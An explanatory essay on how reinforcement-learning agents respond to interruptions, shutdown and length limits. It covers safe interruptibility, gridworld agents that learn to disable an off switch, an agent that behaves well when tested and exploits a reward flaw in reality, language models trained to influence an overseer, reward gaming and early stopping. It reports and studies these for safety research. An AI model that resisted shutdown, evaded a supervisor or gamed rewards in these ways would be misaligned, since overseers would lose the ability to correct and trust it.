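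When each step carries a penalty, whether an agent has reason to seek or avoid a cut-off depends on the value of the whole remaining run. Suppose an agent loses 1 on every step and gains 50 for reaching a goal, and ignore discounting. With k steps to go, the rest of the run is worth 50 − k. If a cut-off counts as zero, the agent has reason to avoid it when the goal is less than 50 steps away and to seek it when the goal is farther. An agent that starts out avoiding the cut-off could therefore try to cause it after a wrong turn that leaves it more than 50 steps from the goal.

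## Which learning algorithms respond to an avoidable cut-off

Some learning algorithms don't account for the reward lost to a cut-off, so an agent may never learn to avoid one even when it has good reason to. This is useful for a robot with a stop button, which shouldn't learn to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong worked out which algorithms have this property and how to modify one that lacks it.

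### Making the interruption part of the agent

In the warehouse example from "Safely Interruptible Agents", the robot learned to stay indoors because the rain shutdowns looked like part of the task. The paper's remedy leaves the environment unchanged and overrides the robot's actions. When someone presses the button, software replaces the robot's next action with a different one, so the data look as if the robot had decided to turn back.

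An interruption scheme has three parts. A function I gives the probability that an interruption should start in the current situation. It might be 1 at the edge of a cliff, or after an operator sends a signal, and 0 otherwise. A second number, θ, is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. The interruption policy, π_INT, determines what the robot does in the meantime, such as stopping or stepping back from the edge. If π is the robot's own policy, its actual behavior is the mixture

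θI · π_INT + (1 − θI) · π

A learner is "safely interruptible" if, however often people interrupt it, it eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. This must hold for any rule I that decides when to interrupt and any policy the learner is made to follow during an interruption, as the probability θ that an interruption takes effect rises to 1 over time.

A two-state example with a discount factor γ of 0.5 shows how an agent can fail this test. In the first state, action a earns 1 and takes the agent to the second state, while action b earns 0.9 and keeps it in the first. In the second state, a earns 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns nothing.

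Without interruptions, the best policy is always to choose a, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Now suppose interruptions take effect at least half the time. The agent's second reward then averages at most 0.5, so even if nothing interrupted it afterward, the policy would be worth no more than

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25/(1 − 0.5) = 1.75

Staying in the first state and repeating b is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. The interruption is behavior-contingent because it can happen only in the second state. An agent that maximizes its reward under these conditions avoids the interruption by staying in the first state, which gives up 0.1 per step. If the operator stopped using the button, this policy would still be worth 1.8, although the agent could then get 2.

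### What the learner assumes about the next action

Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, is named for the data in one update: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The two algorithms move their estimate of an action's value toward different targets.

- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum picks the best known action in the next state.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually took next.

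Suppose the agent moves to the second state and an interruption forces it to take b. When Q-learning updates its estimate for the move, it uses the value of a, the best action available there. The zero reward goes into its estimate for b in the second state, which is correct because b earns nothing there. The forced action doesn't affect the estimate for moving to the second state, which stays at 2. Sarsa uses the value of b instead, so after enough interruptions its estimate for moving falls below 1.8, and the agent stays in the first state.

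The same happens in the warehouse. If we ignore discounting, Q-learning assigns a trip outside a value of 1, the full reward, even if rain stops half the trips. Sarsa assigns it 0.5, so a Sarsa agent learns to sort instead.

Sarsa is an "on-policy" algorithm, so it learns the value of the behavior the agent follows, including the interruptions. Q-learning is "off-policy" because it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows another. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Their corrected version, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in its update from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption makes the agent do something else.

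"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves a weaker version of safe interruptibility, which holds on average over time, for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. The paper presents this as a counterexample to Omohundro and Bostrom's concern about superintelligent agents resisting shutdown. No computer could run this agent, but the proof shows that great learning ability doesn't by itself imply resistance.

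### A button that sometimes has to fail

Q-learning can remain unaffected by forced actions only if the robot also tries the other actions. If interruptions always took effect in some state, the robot would never learn the value of its own choices there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, below 1 and raise it slowly while the robot's rate of random exploration falls toward zero.

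In one of their schedules, on the nth visit to a state, the robot explores with probability 1/√n and an interruption takes effect with probability 1 − 1/√n. Even if someone presses the button on every visit, the robot still makes an uninterrupted random choice with probability at least 1/n. Over many visits, these probabilities add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so the robot never stops trying every action. But the sum grows so slowly that, with two actions to choose from, it guarantees only about five random tries of each in the first 10,000 visits.

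The schedule also means that the software sometimes ignores the stop button. On the robot's hundredth visit to a cliff edge, the software would ignore one press in ten, a high failure rate for a device meant to prevent accidents. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster. The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also assume that the robot can get from any state to any other, so they don't cover a robot that has fallen off the cliff and can't get back.

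Deleting the interrupted runs instead can bias learning too, as Orseau and Armstrong warned. Suppose a risky route earns 1 on half its runs and −1 on the other half, and a supervisor stops four out of five runs that are going badly. Five-sixths of the remaining runs earn 1, so deletion raises the route's average from 0 to 0.67. The robot would then prefer the risky route to a safe one that earns 0.5.

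*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) identifies stricter conditions under which deletion can work. The paper addresses a gap in the original theory of safe interruptibility, which covers only a single learner. In its example, two self-driving cars share a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind. Because the cars earn reward for arriving quickly, Bob's car learns to follow too closely, despite a small penalty for doing so. Adam can still override his own car at any moment, but he is now afraid to brake when he needs to, for instance in snow.

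El Mhamdi and colleagues show that the guarantee holds for an update rule like Q-learning's if each agent observes what all the others do. If each agent sees only its own actions, it can learn from the others' interrupted behavior, and the guarantee fails even in very simple games. In that case, they remove interrupted observations from the data, if the agents can detect them. They prove that the remaining data have the same transition probabilities as uninterrupted data. In their model, the stop signal arrives before the agents act, so it can't depend on how an action turns out. The supervisor on the risky route, by contrast, stops runs because they are going badly, so deleting them distorts the average.

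El Mhamdi and colleagues also defend the slow schedules, which are designed for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step. Faster schedules may therefore work in practice.

### The off-switch gridworld

Leike and colleagues tested the theory on neural-network agents in their off-switch gridworld. An interruption stops the robot on the direct route half the time, unless it first takes a detour to press a button. The interruptions are meant to keep the robot from colliding with workers in a narrow corridor. The detour changes the results by only 4 points, much less than the average loss from interruptions.

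Over a million training steps, A2C (advantage actor-critic), a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button that disables the interruption. Rainbow, a Q-learning agent trained for the same number of steps, ignored the button and the interruptions, as the theory predicted.

Rainbow's result depended on two details of the code. The first was which action the program recorded when an interruption overrode the robot's choice. Suppose the robot chose to move left, toward the goal, but the interruption made it push upward instead, so it stayed in place. Recording "up" correctly teaches Rainbow that pushing upward there doesn't move the robot, and leaves its high estimate for moving left unchanged. If the program had recorded "left", Rainbow would have learned that moving left fails half the time, and the button would have become worth pressing. Leike and colleagues had to change the program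 slightly so that it recorded the action the robot actually took.

The second detail was the number of steps in each update. Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several steps before it bootstraps, and those rewards depend on what the agent actually did and whether it was interrupted. The researchers limited each update to one step to avoid this partly on-policy behavior. They mention that in another of their gridworlds, an agent with three-step updates quickly learned to take self-inflicted damage into account. Most high-performing versions of Q-learning use longer updates, which usually speed up learning, so a developer who wanted this blind spot would have to give them up.

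### Why "on-policy" is the wrong dividing line

A2C is on-policy and Rainbow, in this configuration, is off-policy, but Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this difference does not explain their responses to an avoidable cut-off. They extended the standard model of reinforcement learning to a modified-action Markov decision process, which adds a rule giving the probability of each executed action based on the current state and the agent's whole policy. This model distinguishes the agent's "virtual" policy, what it would do if nothing intervened, from its "empirical" policy, what actually happens.

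When something modifies the agent's actions, Sarsa splits into two variants, both on-policy. Virtual Sarsa, like Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in its update from the agent's own policy, while empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent actually took. In ordinary training, the agent's own policy is the same as the policy it actually follows, so the two variants are identical.

Langlois and Everitt compared them with Q-learning and with an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and favors those with the highest total reward. They used slightly modified versions of the off-switch gridworld and another gridworld from the same collection. In the second, the agent can pick up a flask of whisky on its way to a gold coin worth 50 points. The whisky is worth 5 points, but afterward the agent acts at random 90% of the time.

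| Algorithm | What it uses for the next step | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best known action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | An action from the agent's own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action the agent really took | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Nothing; it sees only the total reward | Yes | No |

Virtual Sarsa behaves like Q-learning although it is on-policy, so what matters is whether the update assumes that the agent will be free to follow its own policy on the next step. (The virtual Sarsa result is a little less solid than the table suggests, because individual runs switched between strategies late in training. The researchers blame a learning rate that they kept fixed.)

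The last column shows a drawback of ignoring the off switch. An algorithm that does so also ignores the damage the whisky does, because in both cases something replaces the agent's chosen actions. Q-learning values the position after the whisky as though the agent could still walk straight to the gold.

### Hiding from a supervisor and fooling one

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways to get around an intervention. An agent can steer toward states where the intervention doesn't happen, for instance by disabling the off switch beforehand. It can also change its policy so that it doesn't trigger the intervention.

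They built a small task to distinguish the two. The agent chooses between doing a job in a simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. Doing the job properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 point more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor tests its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real job and lose 3 points. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

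| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Does the job properly | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

An agent that always did the job properly would average a reward of 1.8. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa keep trying the same exploit, and the supervisor keeps catching them. Empirical Sarsa takes the supervisor into account when it plans ahead, so it stays where there are no checks, but it does not learn that behaving well in the simulation would protect it in reality. The evolution strategy finds the policy that behaves well in the simulation and then cheats in reality, because it compares only whole policies by their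 total reward.

Langlois and Everitt argue that the two lowest-scoring algorithms may be the best, because their behavior makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. This is a good argument while the supervisor is watching and can fix the reward, but it is weaker if the supervisor later leaves, because these agents have learned to exploit the flaw in every situation.

An agent that ignores interruptions can't prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that people interrupt for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. Its owners would want it to accept the interruption and to arrange its work so that stopping does little harm. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that getting both behaviors may need a completely different solution.

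### Overridden actions and changed states

These results all concern interventions that replace the agent's action. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that both lines of work depend on treating the intervention as internal to the agent rather than imposed by the environment. An intervention that changes the state or ends the run affects the estimates of every algorithm discussed here, including Q-learning.

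One example is the supervisor who ends the shift on 10% of fast jobs and 5% of careful ones. With γ = 0.9 and a value of zero after a cut-off, always driving carefully is worth 6.21. One fast job followed by careful ones is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 6.21, or 6.03, so Q-learning would teach the robot to drive carefully. If the supervisor instead only makes the robot wait for one job, and the program records waiting as the robot's own action, Q-learning learns that waiting earns nothing and still values fast driving at 10, so the robot drives fast.

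A programmer can sometimes choose between these two treatments. If the program stored the action the agent intended, Q-learning would treat drunkenness as a property of the world and learn to avoid the whisky. Langlois and Everitt note that an algorithm can therefore get both gridworlds right, but only if its designer decides in advance which interventions the agent should ignore. The simulation task doesn't allow this choice, because its supervisor looks at what the policy would do somewhere else, and no record of the current state and intended action can capture that.

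The override treatment fits permanent shutdown badly. A program could represent shutdown as an endless series of forced "do nothing" actions, but the agent would then never try any other action in the switched-off state. Its estimates for those actions would stay at their initial values, and the proof would no longer apply, because it requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state.

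### Policy-gradient methods register the loss

Most current agents learn by policy gradients, which use the rewards the agent actually collected. Suppose such an agent always chooses a in the two-state example, and let V be the value of the first state. Choosing b once is worth 0.9 + 0.5V, which is more than V whenever V is below 1.8. Interruptions keep V at or below 1.75, so the update makes b more likely, and the agent learns to avoid the second state.

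A2C's behavior in the off-switch gridworld fits this calculation. Leike and colleagues list policy gradients among the methods that aren't safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether methods that search directly for a policy could easily be made safely interruptible.

But policy gradients don't simply maximize reward as the evolution strategy does. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, on a one-step task with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where a rule made the agent more likely to take whichever actions its policy favored least. The evolution strategy learned to favor the worst action, so the rule usually picked a better one, and it earned an average of 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa favored the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE divided its choices almost evenly between the two better actions and earned −0.54, the lowest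 score. Langlois and Everitt left a full explanation of REINFORCE's behavior to later work.

When an agent's earlier actions determine whether it is interrupted, as with the off switch, the reward it loses to the interruption affects policy-gradient updates. PPO, which developers also use to train language models, is a policy-gradient method, so Q-learning's exemption doesn't apply to it.

### Rewarding neutrality about run length

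Another approach leaves the algorithm sensitive to the cut-off and changes the reward. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), which means having preferences only between runs of the same length. Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably picks the first, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. A POST agent would pick the best available way to spend a short run and the best way to spend a long one, but would choose randomly between a short run and a long one.

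Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward for this purpose and tested it in gridworlds. The agent collects coins until a time limit shuts it down. Each grid contains a shutdown-delay button, which the agent can press by moving onto its square to get extra steps. The button makes the time limit behavior-contingent, so an ordinary reward should teach the agent to press it whenever the extra steps are worth the detour.

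Their reward is called DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent plays the same grid many times in a row, and a run length earns less the more often the agent has already chosen it. For a coin of value c in run number i, the reward is

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, and k is the number of lengths available. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, makes the best short run and the best long run equally valuable to begin with.

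If λ = 0.9 and there are two possible lengths, an agent that always collects the maximum for the length it chooses earns 1 in the first run. In the second, it earns about 0.95 if it repeats the same length and about 1.05 if it switches. An agent that always presses the button therefore collects about 1.95 over two runs, while one that chooses at random with equal probability averages slightly more than 2.

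Strict alternation would earn even more, but the agent can't see or remember which lengths it chose before, so it can't alternate on purpose. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy for this reward chooses every available length with equal probability and collects the most it can at that length. In their main test grid, agents with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time. Agents with the DReST reward learned to press it about half the time, and they went for the best coin within reach whether or not they pressed it.

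The researchers don't train agents to avoid the button entirely, because an agent that preferred short runs might try to get itself shut down sooner, possibly by misbehaving on purpose.

### Results from 2026

The first experiments stored the policy in a table and tested it on the grid where the agent had trained. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used neural networks instead. They trained PPO and A2C agents for 100 million steps on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written multiple-choice versions of the task.

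In the table below, usefulness is the share of the available coin value the agent collects, given the run length it chose. Neutrality measures, in bits, how random its choice of length is. With two lengths, a score of 1 means a 50–50 split, and 0 means the agent always picks the same one. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Agent | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
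| PPO | Ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Language model | Ordinary | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Language model | DReST | 1.000 | 0.966 |

The PPO and A2C agents are far from perfectly neutral. In a single grid, a neutrality score of 0.75 would mean choosing one length 79% of the time. The researchers were surprised that these agents were more useful than agents trained with the ordinary reward. They suggest that random choices keep an agent from overfitting to its training grids. The agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training grids and worse on the new ones.

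Two agents can be equally useful in this sense even if one collects more in total. In one grid, a short run can reach a coin worth 2 and a long run a coin worth 4. An agent that always presses the button collects 4 and a perfectly neutral one averages 3, but both have a usefulness of 1. Cullen and colleagues chose this definition because rewarding the total would teach the agent to prefer long runs again.

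### Acting as if shutdown were out of reach

One concern is that a robot that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would not be reassuring. Thornley and colleagues reply that the agent chooses at random in the training grids, where it knows exactly how long each option will last. In the real world, it can only change the odds of a short or a long run. They argue that an agent willing to let chance decide between the two would be foolish to give anything up to improve the odds of the long one, just as it would be foolish to choose to flip a coin and then pay someone to bias it.

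Thornley makes this precise by proving that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a rule called Neutrality+. An agent that follows this rule adds up an option's value at each possible run length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose complying with shutdown is worth 2 to the agent if its run is short and 4 if it is long, and the two lengths are equally likely. Resisting lowers both values by 0.5 but raises the chance of a long run to 90%. An ordinary agent weights the values by their probabilities, gets 3 for complying and 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.3 for resisting, and so resists. A neutral agent gets 2 + 4 = 6 for complying and 1.5 + 3.5 = 5 for resisting, and so complies.

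Cullen and colleagues describe such agents as acting as if they were certain that they couldn't affect their chance of shutdown at any moment. The agent thus treats every cut-off as exogenous, including those it could avoid. But if the agent gave up nothing by resisting in this example, both sums would be 6, and the rule wouldn't stop it from resisting.

Cullen and colleagues tested whether the training carries over by giving their language models 100 prompts with a chance to influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer offered a higher expected reward and less oversight, while the alternative offered a higher reward for any given run length. Models trained with the ordinary reward chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, and models trained with the DReST reward did so 47% of the time. A fully neutral agent would never do it, and 47% is close to what a model would score if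 it had learned to answer at random. Later experiments with two larger models make that explanation less likely, because their average probability of giving something up to influence shutdown fell to 30% and 23%.

### Objections to training for neutrality

Outside a gridworld, nobody can calculate m exactly, because the most an agent could achieve in a run of a given length is unknown. Thornley and colleagues tested how much this matters by leaving out the division by m and making one length more rewarding than the other. With λ at 0.9, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other. A rough estimate of m may therefore be enough, and a lower λ would allow for larger errors.

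Neutrality also addresses only one motive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes the method as stopping an agent from trying to extend its life for the sake of future gains. An agent that accepts its own shutdown could still start other agents to carry on its work, though an exact copy of it would also be neutral.

The hardest objection to neutrality is that whatever gives an agent the wrong goals in training might spoil its neutrality as well. Neutrality is meant to be a backup in that case. Thornley and colleagues answer that neutrality is much simpler than human values and easier to reward correctly, because anyone can observe how long a run lasted. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well neutrality and other trained conditions hold up in unfamiliar situations.

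## Time, token and context limits in the training of language-model agents

A language model writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. An agent built on a language model might fix a software bug by writing out its reasoning, running a command in its sandbox and reading the output. It may repeat these steps for dozens of turns before it submits a patch. Some runs would never reach a submission, so the training software has to stop them.

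*SWE-Master* (2026) trains a coding agent and stops each run after 150 turns, 5,400 seconds or 108,000 tokens of context, whichever comes first. The sandbox can also crash before a run reaches any of these limits.

### Fixed limits and variable speed

The limits are fixed numbers, but the chance of reaching one usually depends on how fast the agent works.

| Cut-off | Can ordinary behavior change the chance of reaching it? |
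|---|---|
| Token limit on an answer | Yes, by writing less |
| Turn limit | Yes, by doing more in each turn |
| Wall-clock timeout | Partly: the agent can avoid slow commands, but a busy server slows it down too |
| Full context window | Yes, by reading fewer or smaller files |
| Sandbox crash | Not if the hardware fails, but yes if the agent fills the memory or the disk |

If each token counts as a step, a token limit is exogenous, like any other fixed time limit, because the agent can finish before it but can't move it. If each turn counts as a step, the same limit is behavior-contingent, because printing one huge file can use up tokens that would have lasted ten turns. Training rewards finishing within the limit whichever unit is used.

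Some crashes happen regardless of what the agent does in a run. In Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), which trained another coding agent, each update needed 512 sandboxes at once. This load, combined with that of other experiments, eventually crashed the program that managed the sandboxes. An agent can, however, avoid a crash that its own code would cause. The agent in *The AI Scientist* (2024), which runs machine-learning experiments, once wrote code that kept relaunching itself until a person had to step in.

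A crash can also depend on an agent's behavior without training the agent to avoid it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's language models, describes a failure late in training, when runs had grown so long that their data no longer fit in a machine's memory. The crash interrupted the whole training program and didn't lower the reward of long runs relative to short ones, so the model couldn't learn from it.

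### No value estimate to fall back on

Bootstrapping from the last state requires an estimate of that state's value, and a popular way of training language models doesn't produce one.

*DAPO* (2025), an open account of training a reasoning model by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, explains the method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It resembles PPO but has no value function. Instead, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the learner compares each answer's reward with the others:

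advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The advantage determines how strongly the update makes an answer more or less likely. The division scales every advantage in a group by the same factor. Some versions leave it out, and so do the examples below.

An answer that stops in the middle has no final result, and GRPO does not estimate the reward it would have received had it continued. The programmer has to give it a score, leave it out, or let it continue. Xiaomi's software can pause a long run while the model updates and resume it afterward, but a run that reaches its overall limit still has to stop.

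### Eight answers to one question

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question. Three are correct, one is wrong and four hit the token limit. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

If the cut-off answers also score 0, the group's mean is 3/8, or 0.375. Each correct answer is 0.625 above the mean, so the update makes it more likely. The wrong answer and the four cut-off answers are each 0.375 below the mean, so the update makes them less likely. It penalizes a cut-off answer that was one line from the correct result as much as one that was repeating itself.

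The alternative is masking, which leaves the cut-off answers out of the update. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a paper on training research agents, masks them but still counts them in the group's average. A programmer can also drop them from the average.

| Treatment of the four cut-off answers | Each correct answer | The wrong answer | Each cut-off answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
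| Masked, but counted as 0 in the average | +0.625 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Masked and dropped from the average | +0.250 | −0.750 | 0 |

When a run that is cut off scores 0, training pushes the model to finish sooner. The warehouse robot avoided the cut-off in the opposite way, by making its shift last longer, because it earned something on every job. The language model earns a reward only by finishing, so extra time helps only if it leads to a correct answer. Training under a token limit therefore gives the model no general reason to keep a run going.

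The pressure can also be weaker than it looks from the scores, because the original GRPO formula averages each answer's update over its tokens. A push of −0.375 is ten times weaker per token in a 20,000-token answer than in a 2,000-token one. *SWE-Master* notes that this favors short correct answers and long wrong ones. Cut-off answers are the longest in the group, so averaging weakens their per-token penalty the most. *SWE-Master* and Together AI's training both divide by a fixed constant instead of the answer's length.

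If all eight answers hit the limit, they all score 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about finishing. The four-legged robot Solo-12 had a similar problem when violating any of its limits ended all future reward.

### Masking favors running on

Masking gives a cut-off answer an advantage of zero, the same as if its reward had equaled the group's average. It therefore implicitly values each cut-off answer at that average, which in the example is 0.375, or 0.75 if the average excludes cut-off answers. This average is B, the cut-off value in the hazard formula.

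Now suppose one answer has only a 20% chance of being correct if the model finishes it. Finishing is worth 0.2 on average, while running on until the limit counts as 0.375 or 0.75, so updates will tend to make running on more likely. An answer that is almost certainly correct is worth close to 1, so the model still does better by finishing it.

Masking uses the same number for every answer in the group, however well or badly each was going. Bootstrapping would avoid this by using a separate estimate for each answer.

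Experiments fit this prediction about length. *VL Norm* (2025) compared several treatments on an arithmetic puzzle, using a three-billion-parameter model. Masking produced the longest answers, which the paper suggests is because overlong answers no longer receive a penalty. A penalty that grows with length produced the shortest answers.

### What the experiments found about accuracy

*DAPO* tested both techniques on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The researchers started with plain GRPO, which penalized cut-off answers, and added one change at a time.

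| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + masking of cut-off answers | 36% |
| + more room to raise the probability of unlikely tokens | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + replacing questions where all answers are correct or all are wrong | 50% |

They argue that penalizing sound reasoning only because it ran too long gives the model a noisy signal about whether the reasoning was valid, and masking removes that noise.

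The gradual penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily until the hard limit at 20,480. A correct answer normally earns 1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through that range, earns 0.5. The penalty can therefore train the model to shorten its answers before any of them hit the limit, much as Solo-12 learned from small violations. But each row includes the changes from all the rows above it, so the 3-point gain doesn't show what the gradual penalty would do without masking.

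Later results are mixed. *VL Norm* found that neither technique helped on its puzzle. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) trained a model in stages with increasing token limits and found that masking helped in the first stage, when the limit was about 8,000. In the last stage, with a limit of about 32,000, the model did better without masking and also wrote shorter answers. A short limit cuts off many answers that were on the right track. Under a longer limit, running out of tokens is probably a better sign that something has gone wrong, so penalizing it teaches the model something useful.

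### Scoring unfinished work

When a coding agent stops, its changes are still in the sandbox, so the software can test them even if the agent never submitted anything.

*SWE-Master* adopted this approach after its training collapsed. Early on, about 20% of runs ended at a limit, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests without submitting. Those runs scored 0, but when the researchers tested the code they left behind, 24.3% of them had already fixed the bug.

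The software now submits the work automatically when a run hits a time, turn or token limit, and the work earns half the usual reward if it passes. In the eight-answer example, one of the four cut-off runs might then earn 0.5. The mean would rise to about 0.44, and the update would push that run up by 0.06 instead of down by 0.375. The agent still has a reason to submit in time, because work with a 60% chance of passing has an expected reward of 0.6 if the agent submits it and 0.3 if the software does.

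Together AI does the opposite and masks every run that reaches a limit, even if the patch works. It argues that an agent can stumble on a correct fix in the first ten steps and then change random files without knowing that it has succeeded, so rewarding the whole run would also reinforce the aimless changes. In a test on a smaller model, masking prevented or delayed a collapse in reward.

Each rule seems to have stabilized the training it was designed for. The disagreement may come from the agents' different starting points, since a mostly competent agent is less likely to fix a bug by accident. *SWE-Master* began with a model that had already been trained on about 60,000 example runs, while Together AI used only reinforcement learning on a general model.

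*SWE-Master* reports that runs took more turns as training went on, even though running out of time halved the reward. The number of steps also rose in Together AI's training. *MiMo-V2.6* describes one experiment where runs lengthened so quickly that more of them hit the length limit, and it became hard to keep improving the pass rate. The benefit of checking one's work often outweighs the pressure to finish.

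### Penalties that teach giving up

A penalty for using too many tokens can make a model abandon hard questions. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this problem for a controller that decides when another model should stop reasoning. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, going over budget incurs a penalty of 0.5, and a model that goes over budget solves the question 20% of the time. Continuing then has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, while giving up has a reward of 0. The paper's reward therefore penalizes wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused, as well as answers that exceed it.

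The penalty for exceeding a limit, rather than the limit itself, gives an agent a reason to give up early. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) compares several ways to enforce a budget. One halts the run before it exceeds the budget and scores the work so far. Another lets the run continue but withholds the reward. If the task reward is never negative, an agent can't score below 0 under either rule, so it gains nothing by giving up. A third rule adds a fixed penalty for exceeding the budget, which restores the incentive to give up.

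A hard limit can encourage short reasoning without any penalty on length. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), a model answers several questions in a row from one token budget, and unanswered questions score zero. Suppose it has 4,000 tokens for four questions. If it spends 1,000 on each and gets 70% right, its average score is 0.7. If it spends 1,300 on each, it finishes only three, so it would need to get more than 93% of those right to beat that average.

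Two other reports from 2026 make their penalties depend on success, in opposite ways. *Long-MDR*, on research agents that work with images and text, penalizes a run for hitting its cap only if the run also fails, so a successful agent can take as long as it needs. *MiMo-V2.6* penalizes length only in successful runs, and only on questions that the model gets right often enough. It takes its reference length from the successful answers to the same question. Not penalizing failed answers for length leaves the model room to explore on hard questions.

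The share of runs that hit the limit falls whether the model becomes more efficient or gives up, so an engineer can't tell which happened from that share alone. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports the share together with accuracy. If both fall, the model is probably giving up.

### Leaving crashes out

Training teams mostly treat infrastructure crashes differently from limits. *SWE-Master* masks runs whose sandbox failed to start. *MiMo-V2.6* uses rules to detect infrastructure failures and keep them out of the update. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another large language model, records why each run failed and excludes runs in which the environment crashed. If more than half of a group's runs remain, the software repeats some of the valid ones to fill the gaps. Otherwise, it discards the group.

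Excluding a crashed run from training makes sense if the agent couldn't have prevented the crash. If the agent caused it by filling the disk, exclusion removes the pressure to be more careful. Exclusion could even encourage crashes, since a failed run gets a negative update and an excluded one gets none. An agent whose tests keep failing would then do better by crashing its sandbox. A fault before the agent's first action, such as a sandbox that never starts, can't create this incentive.

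*GLM-5* also discards a run if the model has changed too much since the run began, because old data can destabilize training. Slow runs are the most likely to be out of date, so the agent's speed affects whether a run is used for training.

*KLong* (2026) handles tasks that can take more than 12 hours by stopping every run at a timeout and lengthening the timeout in stages. A timeout too short for any run to finish is close to an exogenous cut-off, but as the timeout gets longer, whether a run is cut off depends more on the agent's speed.

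### Limits the agent can see

*SWE-Master* tells its agent how many steps remain after every turn, which serves the same purpose as the clock Pardo and colleagues gave their robots.

Without such a counter, an agent trained under one limit may keep the same habits under another. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) trains with at most 60 turns and 64,000 tokens, to save money, but tests with up to 150 turns and 128,000 tokens. An agent that has learned to finish by turn 60 could leave the extra turns and tokens unused.

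Deployed models have reacted to limits too. Anthropic uses the term "context anxiety" for a model's tendency to wrap up its work too early as it nears what it treats as its context limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, showed this tendency strongly. Anthropic's engineers first tried compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary so the agent can continue, but the behavior persisted. They had to clear the context and hand the work to a fresh agent with notes on what to do next.

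With compaction, a run continues after the context window fills. Sonnet 4.5 still behaved as though it were about to run out of room, ending its work early without trying to get more time. This behavior is consistent with a habit learned under hard limits in training, but it doesn't establish that cause. Anthropic notes that models also lose coherence as the context fills up, and a model could have learned to stop for that reason.

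Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behavior was gone when the engineers used the same software with Claude Opus 4.5, so the context resets were no longer useful. Users have still seen the later Claude Opus 4.6 stop for no good reason long before its context was full. Being close to the limit can't explain those stops, but habits learned in training with shorter contexts might.

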